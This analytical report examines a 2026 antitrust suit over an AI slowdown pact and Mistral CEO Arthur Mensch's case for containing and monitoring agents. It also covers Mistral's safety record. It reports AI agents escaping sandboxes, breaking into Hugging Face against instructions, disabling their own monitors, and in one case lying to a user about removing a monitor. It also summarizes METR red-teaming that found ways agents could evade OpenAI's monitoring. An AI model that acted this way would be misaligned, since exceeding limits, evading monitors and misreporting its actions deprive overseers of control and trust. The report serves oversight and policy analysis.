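On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California. The case is *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*. The plaintiffs are AI users in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent all other paying subscribers in the country.

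The plaintiffs rely on section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. They say an agreement to improve AI models more slowly gives subscribers less for their money. They want an injunction, a jury trial and treble damages (three times the loss they can prove).

The complaint contains no leaked emails or secret witnesses. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, quotes its claim that the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". On the plaintiffs' account, the events were as follows:

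- July: senior employees of several laboratories signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.
- 12 September: Amodei proposed pacing and said that a waiver would be needed for some conversations. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favorably the same day.
- 14 September: Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation.
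- 15 September: Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

The plaintiffs argue that Amodei's request for a waiver shows that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk, and that Altman's refusal to wait shows intent. But it is difficult to prove that the companies agreed to slow down at all. Musk's reply did not commit SpaceXAI to anything, and Altman promised only to match Anthropic on evaluators. Lehane's statement is better evidence of cooperation, but companies can work together on safety standards without agreeing to improve their products more slowly.

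The plaintiffs in the suit do not allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake. Their lead attorney, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies control its safety. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, adds that the plaintiffs object to companies replacing individual accountability with collective restraint, which they call a "shortcut", but not to a company slowing down on its own.

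An agreement among the companies to slow down could be illegal even if they all honestly believed it was necessary. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defense because, under the Sherman Act, competitors cannot justify an agreement by claiming that competition itself is dangerous.

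The suit also can't resolve Mistral's complaint about regulation, because American courts generally protect companies that lobby the government for rules, even when their aim is to hurt competitors. This principle goes back to a 1961 Supreme Court case between railroads and truckers. The plaintiffs accept that the companies may ask Congress for regulation or an exemption.

Lawyers disagree about whether the companies need an antitrust waiver. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Evan Miller of the law firm V&E describes several existing ways to cooperate on safety, with different degrees of protection and oversight, and concludes that the companies have more room than the argument over a waiver suggests. An article in Lawfare argues instead that uncertainty about antitrust law discourages laboratories from working together on safety and that policymakers should give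 them clearer protection. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) still included debate over whether an agreed slowdown should count as ordinary safety cooperation or needs special protection. If Miller is right, a request for a broad exemption is harder to justify on safety grounds.

Class actions of this kind usually take months to reach a first ruling, and no news outlet appears to have reported a decision in *Buist* by early December 2026.

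### Warnings before the incidents

Amodei could not have invented his warnings to distract people from the summer's break-ins, because he had been making them for years. His essay cites his July 2023 testimony to the US Senate as an example of his support for regulation. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) appeared on 10 June, a month before the Hugging Face attack. Amodei also argued that June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that AI was advancing far faster than political institutions could respond. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* quotes his warning that the most powerful systems might come to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials".

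The early date of the warnings is strong evidence that they did not begin as a cover, but weaker evidence against the claim that companies later used them as one, since a sincere warning can still become a convenient excuse. The early warnings also make carelessness look worse, because a company that had told senators for three years that AI was dangerous had good reason to check whether its hacking tests were connected to the internet.

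### Costs the companies accept

The companies have made some sacrifices for the measures they recommend, which one would not expect if the debate were only a cover. OpenAI gave up the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic let in evaluators who can publish embarrassing findings. Lawfare also quotes a market-leading AI company as expecting to "slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. According to the article, this would mean halting work on the company's most profitable products.

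However, a conditional offer requires no sacrifice until others accept it, and Anthropic has become less willing to make sacrifices alone. In February 2026, the company dropped a commitment to delay some potentially dangerous research by itself when it believed it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to the law firm Cravath (2026). The change fits both Amodei's view that slowing down alone doesn't work and his critics' view that Anthropic accepts restraint only when its rivals are restrained too.

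The history of regulation in California is similarly mixed. SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, would have required developers of the most expensive models to take safety precautions. OpenAI opposed it. According to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, Anthropic also opposed it at first, then wrote that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that it was not certain of this. Companies that saw safety law mainly as a barrier against competitors might have supported the bill more strongly. But it did not apply to small developers, so it offered the large ones little protection, and their reluctance may only show that they dislike rules that bind them more than they bind their competitors.

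### Self-interest and the reality of the risk

Even if every accusation about motive is true, and Amodei wants a slowdown to keep Anthropic ahead, the agents that broke into Hugging Face would be no less capable and the next ones no easier to control. In Stigler's example, the railroads had selfish reasons to support weight limits on trucks, but heavy trucks still damaged roads. Likewise, Mensch's commercial interest in rejecting a slowdown doesn't prove that he is wrong about negligence.

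Motive matters more for claims that outsiders cannot check. People can learn about the Hugging Face attack from METR's report and the victim's own account, without relying on Amodei. But they have to trust him to some extent when he says that AI has been advancing drastically faster since the summer or that a swarm might be able to take over the internet within a year, because much of the evidence is inside the laboratories. Evaluators could reduce that dependence if they were free to publish their findings and did not rely on the companies for their pay or next job.

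## Containment and monitoring as the alternative

Much of the appeal of Mensch's remedy is that a company can start containing and monitoring its agents tomorrow, without a new law or a promise from its competitors. The remedy's scope is easiest to see in an ordinary office job.

### Safeguards on an invoice agent

A company might use an AI agent to read the invoices that suppliers email, match each one to a purchase order, enter it in the accounting system and prepare the payment. The agent could misread an amount or accept a forged invoice. It could also act on instructions that a fraudster has hidden in an invoice, because language models don't reliably distinguish the text they should process from the instructions they should follow.

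The company starts by limiting the agent's permissions so that it can read purchase orders and draft payments but can't release money or change a supplier's bank details. This is probably the most reliable safeguard, because the accounting system enforces it whatever the agent tries to do. But it doesn't stop the agent from misusing the access it still has, for example by drafting a payment for a forged invoice. The company will also be tempted to widen the permissions, since an agent that can do more saves more work.

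The agent runs in an isolated environment, a separate machine that can connect only to the mailbox and the accounting system. If the agent misbehaves, it can't browse the internet or open the personnel files. But isolation works only if people set it up correctly and the software at the boundary has no exploitable flaws. Each of those conditions failed in at least one of the incidents that became public over the summer.

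Logs record every document the agent reads and every action it takes. They prevent nothing by themselves, but if the agent can't edit them, the company can use them to find out later which payments went wrong and why.

Automatic checks can stop a bad action before it takes effect. Some are fixed rules, such as requiring the bank account on an invoice to match the one on file, but these miss anything nobody thought to write a rule for. Others use a second AI model to review the first. OpenAI, which offers developers similar tools, advises making the agent wait for the check when starting the agent first would be too costly or risky, and running the two at the same time when speed matters more. If they run at the same time, the agent may already have acted when the check finds a problem.

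The agent has to wait for an employee's approval before risky steps, such as any payment above €5,000. An employee who knows the suppliers will notice things that no rule covers, but will notice less after 400 approvals in a day or when the screen shows only the agent's own summary of the invoice.

Somebody must also be able to stop the agent by ending its session and revoking its credentials. That won't recover money that has already left the account, and it helps only if someone notices the problem and has the authority to act.

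Several imperfect safeguards can add up to a good one. Suppose the agent prepares 10,000 payments a month and gets 50 wrong. If automatic checks catch 80 percent of the errors, 10 remain, and if employees catch 80 percent of those, only 2 wrong payments go out. But this assumes that the two safeguards fail for unrelated reasons. A forgery good enough to get past the checks will often fool the employee too, and then the number of wrong payments that go out is closer to 10.

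### What Mistral offers its customers

Mistral's documentation supports Mensch's statement that the company gives business customers systems to monitor their agents. According to Mistral's *Platform overview*, developers build and deploy agents in a console called Studio, and a customer's IT and security staff manage accounts and security policies in a separate console called Admin.

Mistral's *Human-in-the-loop* explains how a developer can make a tool call, such as sending an email or changing data, wait for approval. If the call is rejected, Mistral says, the tool doesn't run and the model answers without its result. The developer has to add this setting to a tool, so the invoice agent will act without approval if its developer forgets. The customer's own software can also give the approval, in which case no human is involved.

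Studio also shows traces, which are step-by-step records of an agent's run. Mistral keeps them for 30 days, so a customer that discovers a forged invoice at the end of the quarter may find the trace gone unless it saved its own copy. Only customers on the Enterprise plan can read traces in Studio, and an administrator can switch the feature off for the whole organization.

A separate audit log records actions taken by users or through API keys (credentials that let software use an account). It is on by default for Enterprise customers, according to Mistral's *How do I enable audit logs for my Organization?*. Mistral's *Audit logs reference* sorts actors into people, API keys and others, with no category for agents. An agent working through a key would presumably appear as that key, so giving each agent its own key would let a customer tell them apart.

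Mistral says administrators can also assign roles and permissions, divide work into separate workspaces and set usage limits. These controls mainly govern people and accounts on Mistral's platform. The customer must still decide what the invoice agent may do inside the accounting system, and that decision probably matters more than any of the tools above.

These features are sensible, and OpenAI's developer guide covers some of the same topics. But product documentation can't show how many bad actions a tool would catch, or whether a capable agent could get past it. Customers would need results from outsiders who had tried to defeat the safeguards, as METR's researchers have at Anthropic and OpenAI.

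### What better engineering can fix

The known incidents lend considerable support to Mensch's remedy. Closing the open connections at Anthropic and Meta, or stopping OpenAI's test after the June alert, required no scientific breakthrough.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) improved its safeguards fairly quickly after agents it was testing acted against real people online. It paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened controls on internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reconsidered how it designs the tests. On 1 October, less than two months after the incident became known, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its evaluations.

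OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar repair that the company had made earlier in the year. Its staff were using a new model that could work alone for very long periods. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox, but this one often kept looking for a way out. Once, it spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, then published its results on a public website, although it had been told to post them only on Slack, a workplace messaging service.

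OpenAI withdrew its staff's access to the model and built a new monitor. The old controls had judged actions one at a time, so they could miss a series of acceptable steps that led to an unacceptable result. For example, an invoice agent's payments to a new supplier might each look normal while the total does not. The new monitor follows the whole session and can pause it. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity.

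OpenAI published this account on 20 July and wrote that it had seen no serious circumvention of its safeguards since restoring access. On the same day, its staff linked the break-in at Hugging Face to the company's own agents. The two facts are compatible because the account concerned a model that employees used for their work, while the attack came from research tests, where monitoring could have been much weaker.

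### What outside testers found

In March, METR (2026) reported that one of its researchers, David Rein, had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems, with the company's help. He found several new vulnerabilities, but none that severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. Yet Anthropic had still not noticed the January break-in by an early version of the same model, and a test of some safeguards reveals little about places where those safeguards are missing.

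METR's exercise at OpenAI went worse for the company. Rein and Kaufman (2026) report on three weeks of testing, starting on 21 July, in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*. They could read OpenAI's internal code and the monitor's instructions, and they interviewed about a dozen of the company's researchers and engineers. They wanted to know how much of the agents' activity the monitoring system covered and whether agents could in principle disable or subvert it.

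METR found several ways in which agents could have avoided OpenAI's internal monitoring. One method could have hidden hundreds of an agent's recent actions, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). METR also estimated that only about 75 to 94 percent of the traffic from OpenAI's more powerful internal agents was eligible for monitoring. When the testing began, OpenAI did not monitor reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward.

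The vulnerabilities show what agents could have done, but they aren't evidence that any agent did it. The gaps in coverage are more damaging to OpenAI because they could arise without a clever agent. OpenAI says it has since patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but METR has not verified this.

OpenAI has also extended the system, and says in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) that it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. The system has four automated layers, including probes of a model's internal activity, an AI reviewer and an AI agent that investigates. People respond to what these layers find. If the system works as described, it closes the largest gap with the kind of engineering Mensch recommends.

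### Agents that interfere with their monitors

METR says OpenAI's monitoring system must have wide coverage and also "withstand deliberate, strategic, and sustained attacks" from the company's own agents (reported in Constantin, 2026, *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system*). This standard makes sense only if agents might work against their monitors.

So far, AI agents seem to hide misbehavior rarely and badly. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, writes that current agents are relatively poor at hiding it from human reviewers, and that the recent incidents left plenty of evidence in logs and reasoning. He links to a case in which OpenAI's monitoring flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Stopping the run took about two and a half hours more, a delay that a company can shorten.

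But the two October episodes in which OpenAI's agents weakened their own monitoring were less reassuring. They happened during routine coding work, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Both agents had considered whether to leave the safeguard alone, then interpreted ordinary instructions as permission to change it. One falsely told its user that it had not removed the monitor. OpenAI suggested that the agents may have been too persistent in finishing their tasks, but admitted that it had no "satisfying explanation".

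Neither agent needed a hostile plan to do this. The obvious remedy is to put the monitor where the agent can't change it, and Rein likewise argues that companies should treat the tools that record agents' behavior as critical to security. The invoice agent, for example, should not be able to change its own logs or the suppliers' bank details.

### Why monitoring is getting harder

Monitors usually examine an agent's actions, the reasoning it writes down, or both. The reasoning can reveal an intention before the agent acts on it, but a model may not write down everything that matters. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue.

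The best evidence that models are becoming harder to monitor comes from AISI, which tests frontier models before their release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) tracked the properties that let monitors catch a model misbehaving. It concluded in December that many of these properties were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

Models also increasingly suspect that they are being tested. In one test in AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Good behavior in such a test is weaker evidence of good behavior in real use, and a company that tests its safeguards on a model that suspects a test may overestimate how well they work.

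AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign of the trend reversing by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that many of the techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood. Mensch's remedy therefore depends partly on a tool that is becoming less effective as models improve. Limits on access should hold up better, because an agent without the credentials to release a payment can't release one by reasoning more cleverly, unless it finds a flaw in the system that enforces the limit. However, newer models are better at finding such flaws.

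### Customers and laboratories

The company with the invoice agent has advantages that OpenAI lacked in July. It uses a finished model for a known job, and it can give the agent only what the job requires. A laboratory works with unfinished models whose abilities it doesn't yet know. In a hacking test, it removes safeguards on purpose and may run thousands of copies of a model at once. It also has to be careful how it uses the monitor's findings in training, because a model that is penalized whenever the monitor catches it misbehaving may learn to hide the behavior instead of stopping it.

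OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* separates these settings, emphasizing sandboxes during research, close monitoring when employees use a model, and protection against misuse and misalignment at scale once customers have it. Tools like Mistral's apply mainly to customer use, whereas the break-ins that best fit Mensch's charge happened during research. His advice is good for businesses that use agents. For laboratories it is right but incomplete, because they already had safeguards, and most of the difficulty is in making those safeguards work on models that nobody has used before.

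### Whether safeguards make a slowdown unnecessary

Containment and a slowdown are compatible, since Amodei wants pacing to give safeguards time to catch up. Organizations have often installed better safeguards during a pause. AISI stopped its riskiest tests until the new controls were ready, and OpenAI withdrew its long-running model while it built a new monitor. According to Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning runs were on hold in August until better safeguards were in place.

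The day before Mensch's interview, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Under such a rule, a laboratory with good safeguards could move quickly, while one without them would have to wait. Mensch could accept this without withdrawing his charge of negligence, since a company that keeps running an unsafe test is the kind he was criticizing.

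He and Amodei would still disagree about whether the whole industry should improve its models more slowly even if each company takes reasonable care. Money can replace some of the time Amodei wants. Altman said in August that OpenAI had shifted a lot of computing power to alignment research and new monitoring systems, which a company can do while it continues to train models. But people also have to test the safeguards, and more computing power only partly speeds that up. METR's researchers examined OpenAI's monitoring as it stood on 21 July and published their findings on 22 October. By then OpenAI had changed the system and launched GPT-6 Astra, so the findings covered safeguards for an earlier generation of models.

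## How Mensch's view of AI risk developed

Mensch's remedy is based on his view that safety depends mostly on how people use a model. He has held this view since 2023, when Mistral released its first model, which had no content filters.

### The model as a programming language

Mistral released that model, Mistral 7B, in late September 2023. It has seven billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and anyone could download and modify it. Critics noticed that it would give detailed instructions for making a bomb, which ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama refused to provide.

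About a week later, Mensch defended the release at a conference held by the technology news site Sifted. "It was not a mistake," he said, according to Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023). He argued that the safest method is to build a model that can answer any prompt and then tell it what it may and may not answer. He said a model is almost like a programming language, which people can use to write malware as well as useful software. He concluded that responsibility for safety "lies with the application maker", though he thought companies like Mistral should give developers tools for building guardrails.

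This division of labor makes sense for a bank that builds a chatbot, because the bank knows what its customers need and can block the rest. It makes less sense when someone downloads the model to learn how to build a bomb, because no application maker is there to stop them. Filters wouldn't stop a determined person for long either, because anyone who can modify a model can train it not to refuse.

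In November 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, Mensch turned this view into a regulatory proposal in a series of posts on X. He supported product safety law and accepted that badly designed automated decisions could do serious damage, but he wanted the rules to apply to finished applications and not to the models underneath. He argued that companies building applications would then demand models they could make safe, and model makers would compete to supply them. But the Act the EU adopted in 2024 also places duties on the makers of general-purpose models, with stricter ones for the most capable models.

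The proposal works only if an application maker can make any model safe from the outside. The bank can filter a chatbot's answers, but it can't easily remove behavior the model learned in training, such as trying a forbidden method when the permitted one fails.

### "Very religious"

In April 2024, Mensch gave the New York Times an interview, which Hogg (2024) relayed in *Millennial boss of French OpenAI challenger says tech CEOs’ obsession with AI*. He described his fellow executives' fascination with AI outsmarting humans as "very religious". The executives were talking about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that performs tasks at least as well as people do. "The whole AGI rhetoric is about creating God," Mensch said, adding that he was a strong atheist and so did not believe in AGI.

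Mensch's objection to the religious tone is a weak argument because it didn't address the forecasts. People may talk about a technology in religious terms and still be right about what it will do. He also expected AI to change work very quickly, and thought people would have to retrain within about two years, not ten. That forecast was about right, at least at his own company. In May 2026 he told French legislators that Mistral's engineers no longer wrote lines of code but gave instructions to agents. His skepticism in 2024 was thus about AI surpassing humans in general, and he never presented AI as a minor technology.

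Mensch also asked for light regulation in Europe and said it wasn't safe to trust American competitors to set the ground rules. Hogg suggested that this might explain why Mensch dismissed the larger dangers. It might, but Mensch's suspicion of the big American companies predated the regulatory argument. He told the legislators that he and his co-founders had started Mistral because their experience at such companies had convinced them that an oligopoly was forming.

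### "Distraction tactics" in New Delhi

Mensch dismissed extreme risk most explicitly on 20 February 2026, in an interview with the newspaper Le Monde and the radio station France Inter at an international AI summit in New Delhi. Sam Altman had told the summit that "true superintelligence" could appear within a couple of years and had suggested an international body for AI modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. In January, Dario Amodei had published a long essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, about dangers including the use of AI to create biological weapons.

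*CEO of Mistral AI says warnings about extreme risks of artificial intelligence* quotes Mensch as calling such warnings "mostly distraction tactics". He said that extreme risks were "still science fiction", and that the real danger in the near future was AI's influence on how people think and vote. He pointed out that the companies warning of extreme risks controlled the tools for exerting that influence.

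In February, Mensch alleged intent when he called the warnings "very deliberately crafted" diversions. He may have meant the same by "cover" in September, though he didn't repeat the allegation in the remarks quoted from CNBC.

Mensch had also voiced his fear about influence before, when he warned of an "information oligopoly" and described AI assistants as possible "thought control instruments". At the same summit, according to French Tech Journal's *SPECIAL FT WIRE EDITION*, he argued that an unchecked concentration of AI power threatened democracy and economic sovereignty. These concerns are serious, but they don't show that the other dangers are imaginary. "Science fiction" is also too broad a label, because a terrorist who uses a chatbot to help make a biological weapon doesn't need superintelligence. One can therefore doubt Altman's forecast and still take that part of Amodei's essay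 seriously.

### Mythos and the French army

On 12 May 2026, Mensch testified under oath to a French parliamentary inquiry into the country's digital dependence. Philippe Latombe, who chairs the inquiry, asked him whether he had been able to try Mythos, an Anthropic model known for finding security flaws, and whether it was as powerful as people said.

Asked about Mythos, Mensch did not say whether he had tried it. He answered that one of Mistral's American competitors was very good at "marketing de la peur" (fear marketing), according to the official transcript, the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026). He used the phrase a month before it made headlines in June. He did not name the company in that sentence, but given the question, he must have meant Anthropic.

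He then argued that Mythos was not exceptional. He said AI's ability to find and exploit software flaws had been rising linearly and predictably for six months, at every company at once. According to him, another American competitor and some Chinese companies had models that did exactly the same, and Mistral's own models could find all the flaws that Mythos was credited with finding.

Mensch gave the inquiry no test results for this last claim. Even if it is true, the models may not be equally good, because a flaw is much easier to find once somebody has published it. Mensch had a good argument against Anthropic's special status, but not against the danger. If many models can find such flaws, more people can use them for attacks, and more companies have to control what their agents do.

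The one danger he did see in Mythos was relying on a foreign supplier for something essential. He said France could not consider letting it scan the army's code, because the resulting dependence would be almost impossible to reverse. The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch warns France* adds that the EU was then negotiating with OpenAI and Anthropic for early access to their best cybersecurity models. Mensch had the same worry about AI in general, warning that a supplier could cut off access. He did not suggest that Mythos might misbehave while reading the code.

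Late in the hearing, Mensch came close to what he would later tell CNBC. He said security became a real issue once models executed code, took irreversible actions or perhaps operated supply chains. Mistral had a safety and security team and gave customers tools to observe their applications and check that they worked as intended. He also acknowledged that human supervision has a weakness, because people tend to be a little lazy and think less as a machine does more for them.

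Mensch took up the subject of agents two months before the break-in at Hugging Face, so he was not merely reacting to his competitors' embarrassment. He discussed the security problems of greater automation again on 2 June, in CNBC's *Can Europe Build an AI Champion?* (2026).

### Who decides how to use a model

In May 2026 Mensch also applied his 2023 view of responsibility to weapons. "Choices about deployment and usage are not our business," he said of defense customers in AFP's *Mistral says would not interfere if its AI is used* (2026). Two weeks earlier he had given the legislators his reasons, arguing that a company has no democratic legitimacy to tell an army what it may do with a tool, but that it has a duty to explain how the tool works and how reliable it is.

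Mensch also saw a danger in holding back. Responding to criticism of AI in warfare, he told reporters that Europe needed its own capabilities because its adversaries were already using the technology, RTÉ reported. He counts not having AI as a risk, so a slowdown looks more dangerous to him than to someone who considers only what the models might do.

Mensch's charge of negligence is consistent with his deference to customers. He holds that the user is responsible, and OpenAI and Anthropic were the users when their agents broke into other organizations, because they were running the agents themselves in their own tests.

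A harder case for the rule would be a customer whose agent broke into another company even though the customer had set it up with reasonable care. The comparison with a programming language doesn't help much here. A program may contain mistakes, but the language it is written in doesn't look for another way to finish the job when the first one fails, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face against their instructions. Telling a capable model what it may do, as Mensch proposed in 2023, is not enough if the model doesn't reliably obey. In September 2026 he said that agents do things people do not expect, which is a good reason to contain them and also a reason to examine how their makers trained them.

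### "Marketing of fear"

On 8 June 2026, the French Institute of International Relations (Ifri) hosted a dialogue between Mensch and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who has long predicted that AI will outsmart humans. Ifri's *AI and Systemic Risks* describes the dialogue as being about how to anticipate and reduce the systemic risks of AI internationally.

Two days later, franceinfo reported that Mensch had accused his American competitors of fear marketing intended to "solidifier des monopoles" (entrench monopolies). He said OpenAI and Anthropic, which were asking for regulation, simply wanted to prevent others from catching up.

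He had explained to the legislators in May how regulation could have this effect. He said new rules add costs that only fairly strong companies can afford, and that large American companies have far more lobbyists in Brussels to influence how the rules apply. He was speaking of European law, including attempts to use it to protect European startups. He thought those attempts had never worked.

Part of his testimony weakens the complaint as it applies to Mistral. The company had five people working on compliance, out of about 1,000 employees. Mensch called this annoying but manageable and said Europe's existing rules were more likely to frighten off new entrepreneurs. Only considerably heavier regulation, such as a licensing system or a limit on training, might keep Mistral from catching up.

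Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, made a similar accusation, warning of a "coordinated campaign" of fearmongering, as Constantin notes. So suspicion of the warnings was not limited to European competitors. Michael was hardly neutral, though, since the Pentagon had been in a public dispute with Anthropic over the military use of its models.

### What was new in September

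From 2024 on, Mensch distrusted the people who warned about extreme AI risks, but he kept changing his account of the warnings' purpose. In February 2026 he said they distracted from AI's influence on voters, in June that they served to entrench monopolies, and in September that they covered up negligence.

These explanations are compatible, because a company can have several reasons to change the subject. Or Mensch may have already decided the warnings were insincere and fitted the explanation to the news. His statements don't show which is right. But the charge of negligence is better supported than the other two, because by September several companies had published accounts of what had gone wrong.

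Mensch also changed his list of dangers when he made the charge. In February, when he described what he saw as the real near-term risk, he mentioned influence on opinion but not agents that break into computers. By September, agents were his main example. The summer's incidents gave him good reason to add them, and his testimony in May shows that he had already thought about the problem.

The incidents did not change his mind about extreme risk. On 8 October, nine days after the CNBC interview, he again played down apocalyptic dangers on France Inter, according to Journal du Net. He was there to present Mistral Large 4, which he said the company had trained with far more computing power so that it could work on tasks "pendant des heures et des heures" (for hours and hours). That ability makes the model more useful but also makes containment more important, because an agent that works alone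 for hours has more opportunities to do something unexpected.

### Science fiction and negligence

Mensch seems to be saying that his rivals both exaggerate the dangers of AI and are careless with something dangerous. The two claims are consistent if they refer to dangers of different sizes. An agent that steals credentials or deletes a company's records harms particular people, and a laboratory can be negligent in letting this happen even if no AI will ever threaten humanity. International Business Times similarly described the charge as a complaint about failures in how companies develop and deploy powerful systems.

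This is probably what Mensch means. Nothing in the quoted CNBC remarks depends on superintelligence, and most of the safeguards he recommends are ordinary computer security. He also said in February that extreme risks were "still" science fiction, which left open the possibility that they could become real later.

But large and small failures may have the same causes. If Amodei is right that a more capable swarm of agents could do catastrophic damage, negligence at today's laboratories makes a catastrophe more likely, because the same companies will be handling the stronger models. In that case, Mensch's charge supports part of the warning he rejects.

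To avoid that conclusion, he needs a reason to expect safeguards to improve at least as fast as the models. His testimony in May suggests one. If the relevant abilities grow in a linear and predictable way, companies can anticipate the next step and prepare for it. Amodei's claim that progress has sped up since the summer contradicts the assumption of linear growth. The incidents are also a problem for this argument, because OpenAI had not expected hundreds of agents to organize themselves. Steady growth in each agent's abilities didn't make the group's behavior predictable.

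## Mistral's own safety practice and commercial interest

Mensch wants companies to contain and monitor their AI agents. Outsiders can't watch Mistral running its own agents, so they must judge the company by its promises, its publications and its models' test results. On that evidence Mistral looks weaker than OpenAI and Anthropic, although none of it directly measures how well Mistral contains its agents.

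### Promises in Seoul and Brussels

In May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, Mistral signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, as did OpenAI and Anthropic. The signatories promised to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and to publish a safety framework, a policy for staying below those thresholds, before the next summit in February 2025. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds. A laboratory that takes this promise seriously has to be prepared to stop, which is awkward for Mensch, who told companies in September 2026 not to slow down.

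Mistral seems to have missed the deadline for publishing a framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published one, including OpenAI and Anthropic but not Mistral. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging Mistral to publish a full framework. Other signatories are also missing from the list, including Samsung, which led Mistral's latest funding round.

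A company can publish a safety framework and still manage risk poorly. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compared twelve frameworks with established risk management methods, and the median score was about 18 percent. A company that copied the best practice of every competitor would still have scored 54 percent. OpenAI and Anthropic both had frameworks when their models broke into other organizations. Publishing a framework does, however, let outsiders hold a company to its own rules.

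In 2025, Mistral, OpenAI and Anthropic also signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers models with "systemic risk", which EU law presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations. Makers of such models agree to write a safety framework, send the EU's AI Office a report on each model and report serious incidents, within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Most of this goes only to the AI Office, so Mistral may have a framework that the public can't read.

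Mistral's newest model, Mistral Large 4, is probably above the EU threshold. Mistral trained it on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell processors. The training took about two months, according to 商傳媒's *Artificial Analysis評測出爐 Mistral Large 4預覽版獲38分* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. Suppose each processor can perform 2.5 × 10¹⁵ calculations a second and training used 35 percent of that capacity. Sixty days is about 5.2 × 10⁶ seconds, which gives

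3,800 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 5.2 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁵

The 35 percent is a guess, and the total would fall below the threshold if the true figure were under about 20 percent. But if the estimate is roughly right, Mistral is required to report Large 4 to the AI Office. The AI Act's open-source exemptions would not apply, because they don't cover models with systemic risk.

### What Mistral publishes about its models

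Mistral has often released little safety information with its models. Microsoft's cloud catalog page for a July 2024 model, *Mistral Large (2407)*, notes under safety evaluations that the provider had not supplied any information. NVIDIA's page for the December 2025 flagship, *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512*, lists the testing data as undisclosed. Mistral may have tested both models thoroughly, but customers couldn't tell from those pages.

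Mistral did better in an older evaluation by MLCommons, an industry group that runs benchmarks. *Mistralai Mistral Large 2402* gives a model from early 2024 an overall safety rating of "Very Good", the second-best of five grades. MLCommons based the rating on the model's answers to prompts about hazards such as hate speech and weapons, so it doesn't cover the other ways an agent with tools can do harm.

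Mistral published more about Large 4. It offered a preview through its own servers on 6 October but withheld the weights, the trained numbers needed to run a copy of the model. For about three weeks, cybersecurity companies, vetted partners and state authorities attacked the model to find its weaknesses. The delay was sensible, since nobody can recall weights after publishing them, and it was also a form of pacing on a very small scale.

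The testers had a version of Large 4 with less moderation and more hacking ability, which they used in what Mistral called "real-world settings". The American break-ins also happened while companies were testing capable models with reduced safeguards, so how well the testers contained Large 4 mattered a good deal.

When Mistral released Large 4's weights, it reported that the model refused 96.6 percent of malicious cyber requests, averaged over three public sets of test prompts. That was the highest rate Mistral measured among open models. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, refused 94 percent, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused 51 percent.

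The refusal rate measures how well a model resists people with bad intentions, not whether an agent with a legitimate task will stay within its permissions, which was Mensch's worry on CNBC. GPT-6.1 Astra, the model that OpenAI cancelled, fell short both on staying within its permissions and on honesty.

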